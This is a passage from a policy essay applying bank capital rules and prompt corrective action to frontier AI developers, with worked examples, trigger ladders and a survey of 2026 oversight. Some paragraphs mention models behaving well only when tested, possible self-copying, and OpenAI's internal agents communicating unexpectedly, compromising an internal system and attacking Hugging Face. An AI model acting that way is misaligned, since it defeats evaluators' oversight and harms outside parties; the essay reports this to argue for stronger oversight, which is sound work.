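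Capital of 40 would remove nearly all the temptation. American banks held about that much after the Civil War, according to Greenspan (1998) in *Financial Regulatory Reform*. Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, thought that returning to that level would greatly reduce moral hazard, but that far fewer banks would be profitable and living standards would be lower.

### Banks and the risk weights

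Regulators chose a lower figure and tried to tie it to risk. The 1988 Basel Accord, an international agreement, required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. A loan to a private company counted in full, a home mortgage usually counted half, and a loan to the government of a rich country did not count.

The weights were crude, and banks exploited them. A loan to a struggling company needed the same capital as a loan to a very safe one but paid more interest, so banks had a reason to sell their safest company loans and keep the riskier ones. The revised rules, known as Basel II, had better weights, but the economist George Pennacchi found in 2006 that banks could obey them and still increase the subsidy they got from deposit insurance. According to Liao, Wu and colleagues, in *Pricing Deposit Insurance Premiums with Moral Hazard*,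 banks could do this by concentrating their lending and off-balance-sheet business.

The rules also left out some kinds of risk. Silicon Valley Bank comfortably met its capital requirements shortly before it failed in 2023. Its government-backed bonds had little or no risk weight because they were unlikely to default, but the bonds lost value when interest rates rose.

Òscar Jordà and other economists compared banks in 17 countries since 1870 and found that countries with better-capitalized banks did not have fewer crises, although they recovered faster. Regulators and investors may demand more capital where they see more danger, which would make capital look less protective than it is. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect capital alone to make an industry safe.

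### Are capital requirements enough?

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that chooses between prudent loans and a gamble that pays the owners more if it succeeds but has a lower average return. The bank lends prudently only if losing its capital and its license would cost the owners more than they expect to gain from gambling.

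A capital requirement gives a bank's owners more to lose, but it also makes the bank less profitable, so its license is worth less. Suppose loans earn 6 percent and the bank's investors expect 10 percent. Capital of 8 then costs the owners 0.32 a year. If they discount future profits at 10 percent a year, the license falls in value by 3.2, which is less than the 8 of capital, so they still have more to lose. At 3 percent, the license falls in value by 10.7, and the requirement makes gambling more attractive. The license loses less value if banks can pass the cost to depositors by paying them less interest.

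Hellmann and colleagues found that a high enough capital requirement stops banks from gambling, but that it has to be wastefully high. A bank that plans to gamble expects to earn more on each deposit, so it offers higher interest to attract more deposits, as Empire Savings and Loan did in Texas. The requirement must be large enough to make even this rapid growth unprofitable. A ceiling on deposit interest would achieve the same result with less capital. The United States had such a ceiling for decades, but it fell below inflation in the 1970s and depositors moved their money elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues suggest tying a new ceiling to the Treasury bill rate, and also mention "speed limits" on bank growth.

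An AI version of a speed limit would restrict how quickly a developer could scale up a new model or increase the number of agents it runs. Without one, a developer could meet a fixed capital requirement and then take on several times as much risk, much as the bank with capital of 8 could.

### What $200 billion more would buy

In the worked example, a developer with $50 billion to lose runs a 2 percent yearly risk of causing a $500 billion accident. If a law made it hold $250 billion, it would increase its spending on care from $0.7 billion to $2.3 billion a year, and the risk would fall to 0.4 percent. Expected harm would fall by $8 billion a year, a net gain of about $6.4 billion after subtracting the extra $1.6 billion spent on care. The rule is worthwhile only if tying up the additional $200 billion costs less than about 3.2 percent a year.

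| Money the developer can lose ($ billion) | Care per year ($ billion) | Chance of accident per year | Yearly gain compared with 50 ($ billion) | Highest yearly cost of the extra capital at which the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 2% | – | – |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1% | 4.3 | 8.6% |
| 150 | 1.8 | 0.67% | 5.6 | 5.6% |
| 250 | 2.3 | 0.4% | 6.4 | 3.2% |
| 500 | 3.0 | 0.2% | 6.7 | 1.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first $50 billion of extra capital. Going from $150 billion to $250 billion adds only about $0.8 billion a year to the benefit. If capital cost 3.2 percent a year, the best requirement would be about $110 billion. Shavell also concluded that the best requirement is generally smaller than the harm.

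In the example, small capital requirements do not make the developer safer, because a developer with less than $25 billion at stake spends nothing on care. Requiring a startup with $5 billion to hold $20 billion would let victims collect more but leave the risk at 4 percent.

The cost of the capital is hard to estimate. A developer could invest the money in Treasury bills, so the cost is only the gap between what the bills pay and what its investors expect. If investors want 10 percent and bills pay 4 percent, the cost is 6 percent a year, and only the $100 billion requirement in the table is worth its cost. But a company with a lot of safe assets is a safer investment, so its investors should accept a lower return. The true cost might then be mainly taxes and the data centers the company couldn't build. Economists have debated the same question about banks for decades. Hellmann and colleagues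 reason that if capital were free, regulators would demand plenty of it and banks would not object.

Some argue that a capital requirement on a whole industry raises the price of capital for everyone in it. If five labs each needed another $200 billion, they would have to raise $1 trillion in total. Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe.

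The developer must also lose this capital before any backstop pays, or holding it will not make the developer more careful.

The formula assumes that precautions make accidents less likely, but some make them less severe instead, such as a way to shut down runaway agents quickly. A developer that can lose at most $50 billion gains nothing by limiting a $500 billion accident to $200 billion, because either would bankrupt it. If it had $250 billion to lose, limiting the accident would save it $50 billion. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's model for such precautions and found that it can be best to ban everyone who couldn't pay for the full harm.

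### Cash, bonds, insurance and guarantees

A law could let a developer with $50 billion meet a $250 billion requirement in several ways. All of them would nominally give victims the same protection, but they would have very different effects on how careful the developer is.

| Source of the other $200 billion | Chance of accident per year in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cash in a trust | 0.4% | Ties up the money |
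| Insurance, if the insurer sees how careful the developer is | 0.4% | Few insurers can see this, and none sells so much cover |
| Insurance, if the insurer can't see it | 2.2% | Weakens care slightly |
| Bond from a financial firm | 0.4% to 2.2%, depending on the collateral | With full collateral it costs as much as cash |
| Guarantee from a parent company | 0.4%, if the parent controls the lab's safety | The parent may move its assets |

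The capital has to be cash, which is simplest, or something close to it, because a lab's other assets may be worth little after a catastrophe. Trout notes that most of AI startups' assets are either intangible, such as algorithms and brands, or the skills of staff who can leave. Data centers are easier to sell, but their price would also fall if a disaster frightened people away from AI.

A developer that buys a bond pays a financial firm to guarantee compensation for victims. If the firm has to pay them, it can demand repayment from the developer. That right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt, so a cautious firm would ask for collateral beforehand. The more collateral it asked for, the more the bond would resemble cash in a trust. In a study of oil and gas drilling cited by Trout, Boomhower found that small companies did less environmental damage after Texas made drillers post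 bonds or show other financial backing. Some production also moved to larger companies with better records. This is probably the closest real-world test of a financial responsibility rule, but well-known drilling hazards are much easier to prevent than an accident with a new kind of AI.

Shavell showed that the best compulsory insurance rule beats the best minimum-assets rule if insurers can see how careful their customers are. An uninsured person with $100,000 who could cause $1 million of harm saves only $100 in expected losses by cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of insurance whose price depends on care, the same precaution cuts the premium by $500. Compulsory insurance also excludes fewer people, because some can pay a premium but can't put up the full sum. If insurers can't see how careful customers are, an assets rule may be better, because paying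 the premium leaves the customer with less to lose. The risk in the table rises to 2.2 percent for this reason.

AI insurers are for now closer to the blind case, and they couldn't supply $200 billion anyway. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Trout proposes a much smaller mandate, with policies of $2 billion or more that cover the catastrophes insurers usually exclude. Trout expects private insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million each, so the labs would have to set up a mutual insurer, or the government would make insurers cover them jointly.

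A $2 billion policy would lower the example's risk from 2 percent to 1.9 percent at best, so Trout's plan depends on insurers inspecting the labs and insisting on better practices. Trout's survey of research on pollution insurance gives some reason to think this could work. In that research, cover for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, tended to reduce harm, although cover for frequent, small spills sometimes made companies more careless.

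With a parent guarantee, a richer company promises to pay what its subsidiary can't. The law could also impose this liability on parents or lenders without their consent. Shavell points out that imposing it improves care only if the parent can see what the subsidiary is doing, and that companies may respond by moving assets out of reach. Limited liability protects shareholders' personal fortunes, so without a guarantee a rich owner adds little to what victims can collect. Trout judged in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI was less judgment-proof than other startups, partly because Musk was the world's richest person, but victims could reach his money only if he had promised it or chose to contribute.

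### Companies that insure themselves

Alphabet and Microsoft could meet an insurance requirement through captives, which are insurers they own. A captive has no independent reason to question its owner's optimism or to slow its owner down in a race with rivals. Trout proposes that the law bar developers from using captives and from complying simply by holding enough money.

Shavell's analysis gives a reason to be less strict about captive insurers. A captive that holds $200 billion of its parent's cash has the same effect as a trust, because the parent loses the money in an accident. If outside insurers can't see how careful a developer is, a captive may be better for safety than an outside policy. But if the captive holds its parent's shares or debt, those assets would become worthless just when victims needed them. A law that allowed captives would therefore have to specify which assets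 they may hold.

Trout's objection is stronger if the real problem is overconfidence or racing, because capital requirements of any form might then do little to change how the labs' leaders behave. Outside inspection would matter more than the developer's stake, and a captive insurer, being owned by the developer, would not provide it.

### Who would be shut out

A capital requirement large enough to make the example's developer more careful would exclude many smaller companies. In 2025 investors valued Mistral, a French developer, at about $6 billion, less than a quarter of the $25 billion below which the example's developer takes no care.

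Shavell showed that a minimum asset requirement is worthwhile if the average benefit of letting everyone take part is smaller than the harm they would be expected to cause while taking no care. In the example, that harm is $20 billion a year, so it would make sense to exclude a developer with no assets unless its work was worth more than that to society each year. Few startups could meet that test, though most don't build models that could cause $500 billion in damage.

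Some companies could meet a capital requirement by borrowing, because a lab with good prospects can raise money against its future profits. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would find this much harder. Their users get most of the benefit without paying, so there are few profits to borrow against. A large requirement could end the release of open models that are valuable and fairly safe. But a developer can't recall or monitor an open model once people have copied it, so there is a strong case for excluding dangerous ones. A national rule also wouldn't stop people from downloading models released in countries without one.

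The requirement could instead grow with the damage a developer's models could do, and exempt small models. Trout suggests scaling smaller developers' compulsory cover with how much they do. Regulators would then need a measure of danger, and developers would have the same reason as banks to look for risks it undercounted. If the rule counted the computing power used to train a model, for example, a developer could train a smaller model and give it more computing power when it runs.

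### Does a high share price do the same job?

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19, 2026, and investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). If a $500 billion accident would destroy all of that value, the company's owners would lose more than the accident's cost to others. In the example, a developer with $1.75 trillion to lose would spend $4.2 billion a year on care and reduce the risk to 0.06 percent, which is more cautious than the ideal. Share value works like a bank's charter value, and on this argument a capital requirement would add nothing.

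A developer's market value would not compensate victims, because its share price would collapse in the same accident. Investors valued Silicon Valley Bank at about $16 billion two days before it failed. Only the money a developer holds would be left for victims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand before it went public, along with commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. A capital requirement would oblige Anthropic to keep the $131 billion, which nothing does now.

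Share value also does the least to restrain a company when restraint is most needed. A rival's breakthrough or a general fall in technology shares could wipe out much of that value without any accident, leaving owners with little to lose and a reason to gamble, like the owners of the insolvent savings and loans. Prices can move quickly. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week, erasing about $250 billion of the first day's value. They have since more than recovered.

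Owners can also find it worthwhile to risk losing everything if the prize for winning a race is large enough. Suppose that releasing a model early adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out a $1.75 trillion company. This costs its owners $17.5 billion on average. If winning the race would gain them $5 trillion, an early release is worth the risk to them if it raises their chance of winning by more than 0.35 percentage points. Most of that gain would come at the expense of rivals, and people outside the company would bear part of the extra risk.

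Caution can also threaten a high share price. Anthropic has warned investors that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. According to Mowshowitz, the company also says it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. Owners who believe this may think that holding back puts the $1.75 trillion at risk. By contrast, a developer can't lose money in a trust by falling behind.

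The people who would lose the most money may not make the decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board. The founders presumably own ordinary shares too, so a crash in the share price would hurt them, but outside investors who wanted a more careful company could not outvote them. The trustees might insist on more caution than investors would, but because the company's charter commits it to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, not because of the share price.

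## Prompt corrective action

A capital requirement does little if nobody acts when a firm falls below it. When hundreds of savings and loans fell below their requirement in the early 1980s, their regulator lowered it. In December 1991 Congress took away much of bank supervisors' discretion over how to respond. Under prompt corrective action, they must impose set restrictions on a bank as its capital shrinks, and close it while it still has a little capital left.

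### Why supervisors wait

Supervisors have personal reasons to let a troubled firm carry on, a decision known as forbearance. Suppose that closing a bank today would cost the deposit insurance fund $1 billion. If the supervisor waits, the bank has a 40 percent chance of recovering at no cost to the fund and a 60 percent chance of failing later at a cost of $3 billion. Waiting costs the fund $1.8 billion on average. But the supervisor may still prefer to wait, because closing the bank means taking the blame for a certain loss, while the later loss may never happen or may come after the supervisor has left office. Closing a bank also leads people to ask why its supervisors didn't notice the trouble sooner.

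Politicians often push for delay too. In 1987 five US senators met the regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings and Loan, whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for them. The government didn't seize Lincoln until 1989, and the bank's collapse cost taxpayers about $3 billion. The economists Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç found in 2005 that governments in emerging markets were much less likely to take over a failing bank shortly before an election than after one.

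Delay also benefits a bank's owners a lot, because Merton's option is worth more the longer it lasts. For the cautious bank with no capital, cutting the guarantee from a year to 90 days would halve its value from 2.0 to 1.0. A rule that forces supervisors to act quickly shrinks the subsidy even if the bank's premium and loans stay the same.

### Five categories and a deadline

The law, published on govinfo, sorts banks into five categories by their capital. Regulators set most of the percentage cutoffs. The table gives two of the main ratios in use today. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, and the risk-based ratio compares it with assets weighted by risk. A bank's worst ratio decides its category.

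| Category | Leverage ratio | Risk-based ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | 8% or more | Needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits from brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Below 8% | Must file a recovery plan and stop growing |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 6% | Must raise capital or merge, or accept other severe restrictions |
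| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | Receiver within 90 days |

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital. The supervisor must reject the plan if it depends on unrealistic assumptions or would noticeably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank can't expand its assets, open branches or enter new lines of business. These limits would have stopped Empire Savings and Loan's rapid expansion.

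At the next stage the supervisor must take at least one action from a list, which includes ordering the bank to sell shares, replace its managers, shrink, or give up risky activities. The supervisor must order a share sale or a merger and cap the interest the bank pays on deposits, unless it decides that these steps wouldn't help. Senior executives can't receive bonuses or raises without written approval.

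A critically undercapitalized bank must get a receiver within 90 days. The receiver, usually the FDIC, takes over the bank, sells what it can and pays the creditors. The supervisor can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor puts its reasons in writing, and that decision expires after another 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the calendar quarter that starts 270 days after it reached that level, a receiver becomes mandatory unless the bank is solvent and improving and the heads of both agencies certify that they don't expect it to fail.

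The FDIC has a say because its fund pays if the bank's supervisor waits too long to act. The law also makes delay embarrassing by requiring an inspector general to report on any failure that costs the fund more than $50 million. The report, which is available on request, must explain why the loss happened and how the supervisors performed.

The 1991 act also requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in whichever way costs the deposit insurance fund least. Since 1995 the FDIC has not been allowed to protect uninsured depositors if doing so would cost the fund more. The only exception is for failures that threaten the whole financial system. Using the exception requires a recommendation from two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and approval from the Treasury secretary after consulting the president.

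### The record since 1991

By the FDIC's count, 1,617 banks, not including savings and loans, failed or needed its help between 1980 and 1994. They had about $300 billion in assets, and the failures and rescues cost roughly $36 billion, or about 12 percent of that. After the new rules took effect, failures became rare, and there were none in 2005 and 2006. The economy was strong for most of those years, so the rules don't fully explain the decline. But the economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital in response to the law without making riskier loans to compensate.

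The 2008 crisis went much worse. Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks with about $690 billion in assets failed, costing the fund about $73 billion, or about 11 percent of their assets. That was hardly better than before. Nearly half of those assets belonged to Washington Mutual, which cost the fund nothing because JPMorgan Chase bought it. Without Washington Mutual, the loss was about 19 percent.

If accounts were accurate and supervisors closed banks when equity reached 2 percent of assets, the fund would lose almost nothing. Losses of 19 percent imply that many banks were worth far less than their books showed, although selling a failed bank's loans in a crisis also lowers their price.

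The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reached a similar conclusion in 2011, in a study required by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, the GAO looked at whether the thresholds and other financial indicators helped regulators deal with trouble at banks. It found that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses, because a bank's capital drops only after the bank admits that its loans have gone bad. Weak earnings, poor loans and heavy concentration in one kind of lending gave earlier warning. The GAO's options included raising the thresholds and adding a trigger other than capital, but capital is still the only automatic trigger.

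Silicon Valley Bank had a leverage ratio of about 8 percent at the end of 2022, above the 5 percent it needed to count as well capitalized. Its accounts left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity, and its holding company had about $16 billion of equity. Subtracting those losses would have reduced its tangible equity to less than 1 percent of assets, or about 2.5 percent after allowing for the tax savings. At market prices, the bank was critically undercapitalized or close to it months before it failed.

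The Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank counted 31 open supervisory findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors were planning to lower its rating for interest rate risk when it collapsed. The review concluded that they had been slow to recognize how serious the problems were and slow to force the bank to fix them. The 1991 law lets a supervisor treat a bank in an unsafe condition as if it were one capital category lower, but this has very little effect on a well-capitalized bank.

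On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. By the next morning, when California's regulator closed the bank, they had asked for about $100 billion more. The bank failed too quickly for the 90-day deadline to matter. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and two days later the authorities used the exception for threats to the financial system to protect all of them. In November 2023 the FDIC put the cost of covering the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank at $16.3 billion, which it billed to other banks, mostly large ones.

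### Choosing triggers for AI developers

An AI version of prompt corrective action would need something to measure, thresholds, an action for each threshold and an official who has to act.

The closest equivalent to bank capital is the money a developer can lose. In the worked example, the yearly risk of a $500 billion accident rises from 2 to 4 percent as that sum falls from $50 billion to $25 billion. A regulator could therefore forbid dividends and larger training runs when a developer's liquid funds fall below $50 billion, and require it to raise money or close when they fall to $25 billion. Accountants could check these amounts, but a rich developer with a dangerous model would still pass, just as Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until it failed.

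A better early warning is a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, for which the developer has no adequate safeguard. Testers can check for both the ability and the safeguard before anyone is hurt, but their tests are unreliable. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

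Unreliable tests can still be useful if the first response to a bad result is mild, such as a second test. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 14 models, about two-thirds of them safe, so halting all 14 would mostly stop safe models. But if a second, equally accurate tester examines those 14, it will flag about 5, of which 4 are dangerous. This works only if the testers make different mistakes. A dangerous model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could pass both.

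Serious incidents are easier to verify. They are a late warning, as falling capital is for a bank, unless the rule also counts near misses. A rule that penalizes incidents gives developers a reason to hide them, so it would have to penalize concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

Loss of insurance would be the simplest trigger for corrective action, because an insurer that refuses to renew a policy has already judged the risk with its own money at stake. But the trigger should apply only when one developer loses cover that its rivals keep. Insurers have been excluding AI from policies across the economy, so a trigger that applied to every withdrawal could halt every lab in the same month for reasons unrelated to safety.

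A security breach matters most if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thief can then run it without the developer's safeguards. The regulator could also hire hackers to attempt a theft and treat their success as a trigger for corrective action, without waiting for a real theft.

### What should happen at each step

The cost of an action should determine how much evidence the regulator needs. The most careless developer in the example, with a 4 percent yearly risk of the $500 billion accident, causes about $1.7 billion of expected harm a month. If halting its work costs society $2 billion a month in lost research and service, the halt isn't worth it. It would be worth it only if the yearly risk were above about 5 percent, and the danger would return afterward unless the developer used the time to improve its safeguards. If cutting the developer's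 experimental agents off from the internet would cost only $0.2 billion a month and halve the risk, it would prevent about $0.85 billion of expected harm a month.

The ladder below borrows its structure from the bank law. The deadlines are illustrative, and much shorter than for banks.

| Step | Trigger | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Current tests and insurance | Routine inspection | – |
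| Watch | One tester finds a dangerous ability without a matching safeguard, or the developer has a near miss | Testing by a second outside team, a plan to fix the problem, close monitoring of internal use | 2 weeks |
| Restricted | The second team agrees, the plan fails, insurance lapses or test hackers reach the weights | No wider release, no larger training runs, no internet access for experimental agents | 2 days |
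| Critical | A serious accident, stolen weights, or a catastrophic ability that the developer can't contain | Halt to training and internal use, and an official takes control of the weights | Hours |

At the last two steps, acting quickly matters more than the size of the penalty. A developer, like a bank, can move back to a lower step by fixing the problem and passing the tests again.

The regulator should be required to act at each step, as bank supervisors are. Any exception should be in writing, expire after a short time, and need approval from whoever pays for the backstop. If the backstop pays out, an independent investigator should publish an account of what the regulator knew. A developer that ignores an order shouldn't lose its cover, since that would punish the victims. Its owners could lose control of the company instead.

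Such a rule could also restore the care that a backstop removes. In the example, a developer with $50 billion to lose spends $0.7 billion a year on care, although the ideal amount is $3 billion. Spending the ideal amount would leave it $1.4 billion a year worse off than under its own best plan, even after counting its smaller expected losses from accidents. It would therefore comply if neglect were certain to bring a halt costing it more than that. A developer with only $25 billion, which a capital requirement might exclude, would comply to avoid a halt costing about $2 billion. If inspectors caught neglect only half the time, the halt would have to cost twice as much. The incentive works even if the developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, but only if inspectors can tell care from neglect.

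Congress has already adapted prompt corrective action to a different kind of institution, the credit union. The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 1790d*, required the credit unions' regulator to design a comparable system that took account of their cooperative character. Credit unions have no shareholders and can't raise capital by selling stock, so ordering them to do so would be useless.

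### What existed at the end of 2026

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks that resemble the first half of such a ladder. The companies list dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards as models approach them. Anthropic's 2023 framework committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It could make that change itself, whereas a bank can't rewrite its capital categories when it is about to fall into a lower one.

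Even if a company leaves its thresholds alone, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it has crossed one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of Anthropic's report, the company put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A bank's category, by contrast, changes when its capital ratio drops from 8.01 to 7.99 percent, whether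 or not its managers agree.

METR knew this because Anthropic had given it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like an employee's and would publish its assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment and desks but can require them to remove some sensitive findings. These terms improved on those of an earlier METR review, which Anthropic could have vetoed altogether, although it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

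Under the new terms, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, while the largest American banks have dozens of examiners on site all year.

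Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, partly because METR is small and socially close to the labs, and partly because it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the strongest. A bank examiner's opinion can raise a bank's premium and restrict its activities, while METR can only publish its findings. Publishing can help, as the dispute over the factor of two showed, but the developer still makes the decision.

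The objection that developers pay for their own evaluation is weaker. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the consulting firm and Anthropic each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see. National banks also pay fees to their supervisor, without obvious harm. The danger comes when a company can choose who inspects it. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it to a more lenient regulator. Congress abolished that regulator after the financial crisis.

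California and New York require developers to report some incidents, but neither state's law requires officials to restrict a developer in response. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to influence AI policy well beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and gives oversight to an office within the department that supervises the state's banks.

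Amodei's November proposal comes closest to the upper steps of the ladder. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block internal training and use as well as public releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Amodei argued against relying solely on self-regulation by large technology companies, because a single defector could endanger everyone.

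The proposal would let the government block a model but would not require it to. Savings and loan regulators also had the power to close insolvent firms in 1983. A critic might add that the limits would suit a company already in the lead. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Restrictions that apply only to developers that fail a test would be less open to this objection than a speed limit for the whole industry.

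Anthropic has also restrained itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz also reports that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Anthropic can end either measure at any time.

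Congress may take up the subject after Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027, though a Columbia University professor told Stanton that President Trump would probably veto any regulation.

### Harm before release

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 bears on where the ladder should start, because a ladder that restricted only public releases would not have applied to it. The attack happened during OpenAI's security testing and, according to OpenAI's technical report, was carried out mainly by a research model that the company used only internally. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models, which used to be the norm, could not have caught it. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, was preparing to become an embedded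 evaluator, but the fact that the attack happened during internal testing supports its argument.

There were earlier signs. In May, OpenAI's agents used an internal software system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same system and caused an outage, but testing continued. Under the ladder above, OpenAI would have been on watch after the May episode, and its agents would probably have lost internet access after the outage until the company fixed the weakness. But labs run many tests, and without hindsight an inspector in May might have dismissed the agents' messages as a curiosity. Bank deadlines would have been far too slow, since the 45 days a bank gets to write a plan would have used up most of the time between the first sign and the attack.

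OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring it uses in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Requiring at least that much monitoring inside the lab would be an easy first step.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, five days before OpenAI said that its own agents had done it (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Nobody was hurt, so the incident might not have counted as critical under California's definition. Liability would also have done little, because the damage was small. A near-miss trigger would have helped because it doesn't require large losses.

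### A model that outlives its maker

When the FDIC closes a bank, the bank stops making loans. But after an AI developer closes, its models may keep running on the computers of people who stole them, customers who hold copies, or anyone who downloaded an openly released version. An agent might also have copied itself elsewhere. Closing the company could even make things worse, because the people who best understand the model would lose their jobs.

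The official who takes over a failed lab would therefore need to secure the weights, keep the safety staff and pay them to help defend against the stray copies. This arrangement would resemble a bridge bank, a temporary company the FDIC sets up to keep a failed bank's services running. The FDIC created one for Silicon Valley Bank and sold it within two weeks. A bridge lab could keep existing models working for hospitals while stopping all new training, and the old owners would lose their shares. Large banks already have to write plans for their own orderly failure, and AI developers could do the same.

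A bridge lab would also make it easier to believe that the government would let a developer fail. A refusal to rescue is least believable when customers can't do without the company's models. If a bridge lab kept those models available while the shareholders lost their investment, the government would have less reason to rescue the shareholders.

Corrective action doesn't help after a developer openly releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. For those models, the strictest step has to come before release. The backstop also remains exposed after the developer is gone and can no longer be charged, so the fund would have to collect the premium for later accidents in advance.

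### When a rival country is close behind

A government that fears a rival will be tempted to go easy on troubled firms even if the law forbids such forbearance. In 1987, Congress ordered savings and loan regulators to do this for some firms, four years before it banned the practice for banks. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

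Suppose officials value the national lead at $5 trillion and think a six-week halt at the top lab would raise the chance of losing it by 2 percentage points. They would put the cost of the halt at $100 billion. To justify that, the halt would have to cut the chance of the $500 billion accident by at least 20 percentage points, so officials would waive almost every halt. Developers would know this, and the threat of a halt would no longer make them careful. The lower steps, outside testing and better monitoring, take almost no time, so officials would have much less reason to waive them.

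Amodei proposes making delay less costly through export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centers and stronger protection of model weights. If these measures cut the added chance of losing the lead to 0.2 percentage points, the same halt would cost $10 billion and be worth imposing for a 2-point reduction in risk. However, officials who want to avoid a halt would make the estimate, and the developer would be lobbying them.

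A waiver for national security should therefore be at least as hard to get as the exception that protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. It should require written agreement from several agencies, an expiry date and a later public report. That standard can still be met quickly, since the authorities approved the bank's exception over a weekend. A waiver is harder to justify when the trigger is a security failure, because a rival that steals a model's weights gains the lead without building anything. A government worried about China would have every reason to enforce that trigger, even against its own leading lab.

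## Where the comparison with banks fails

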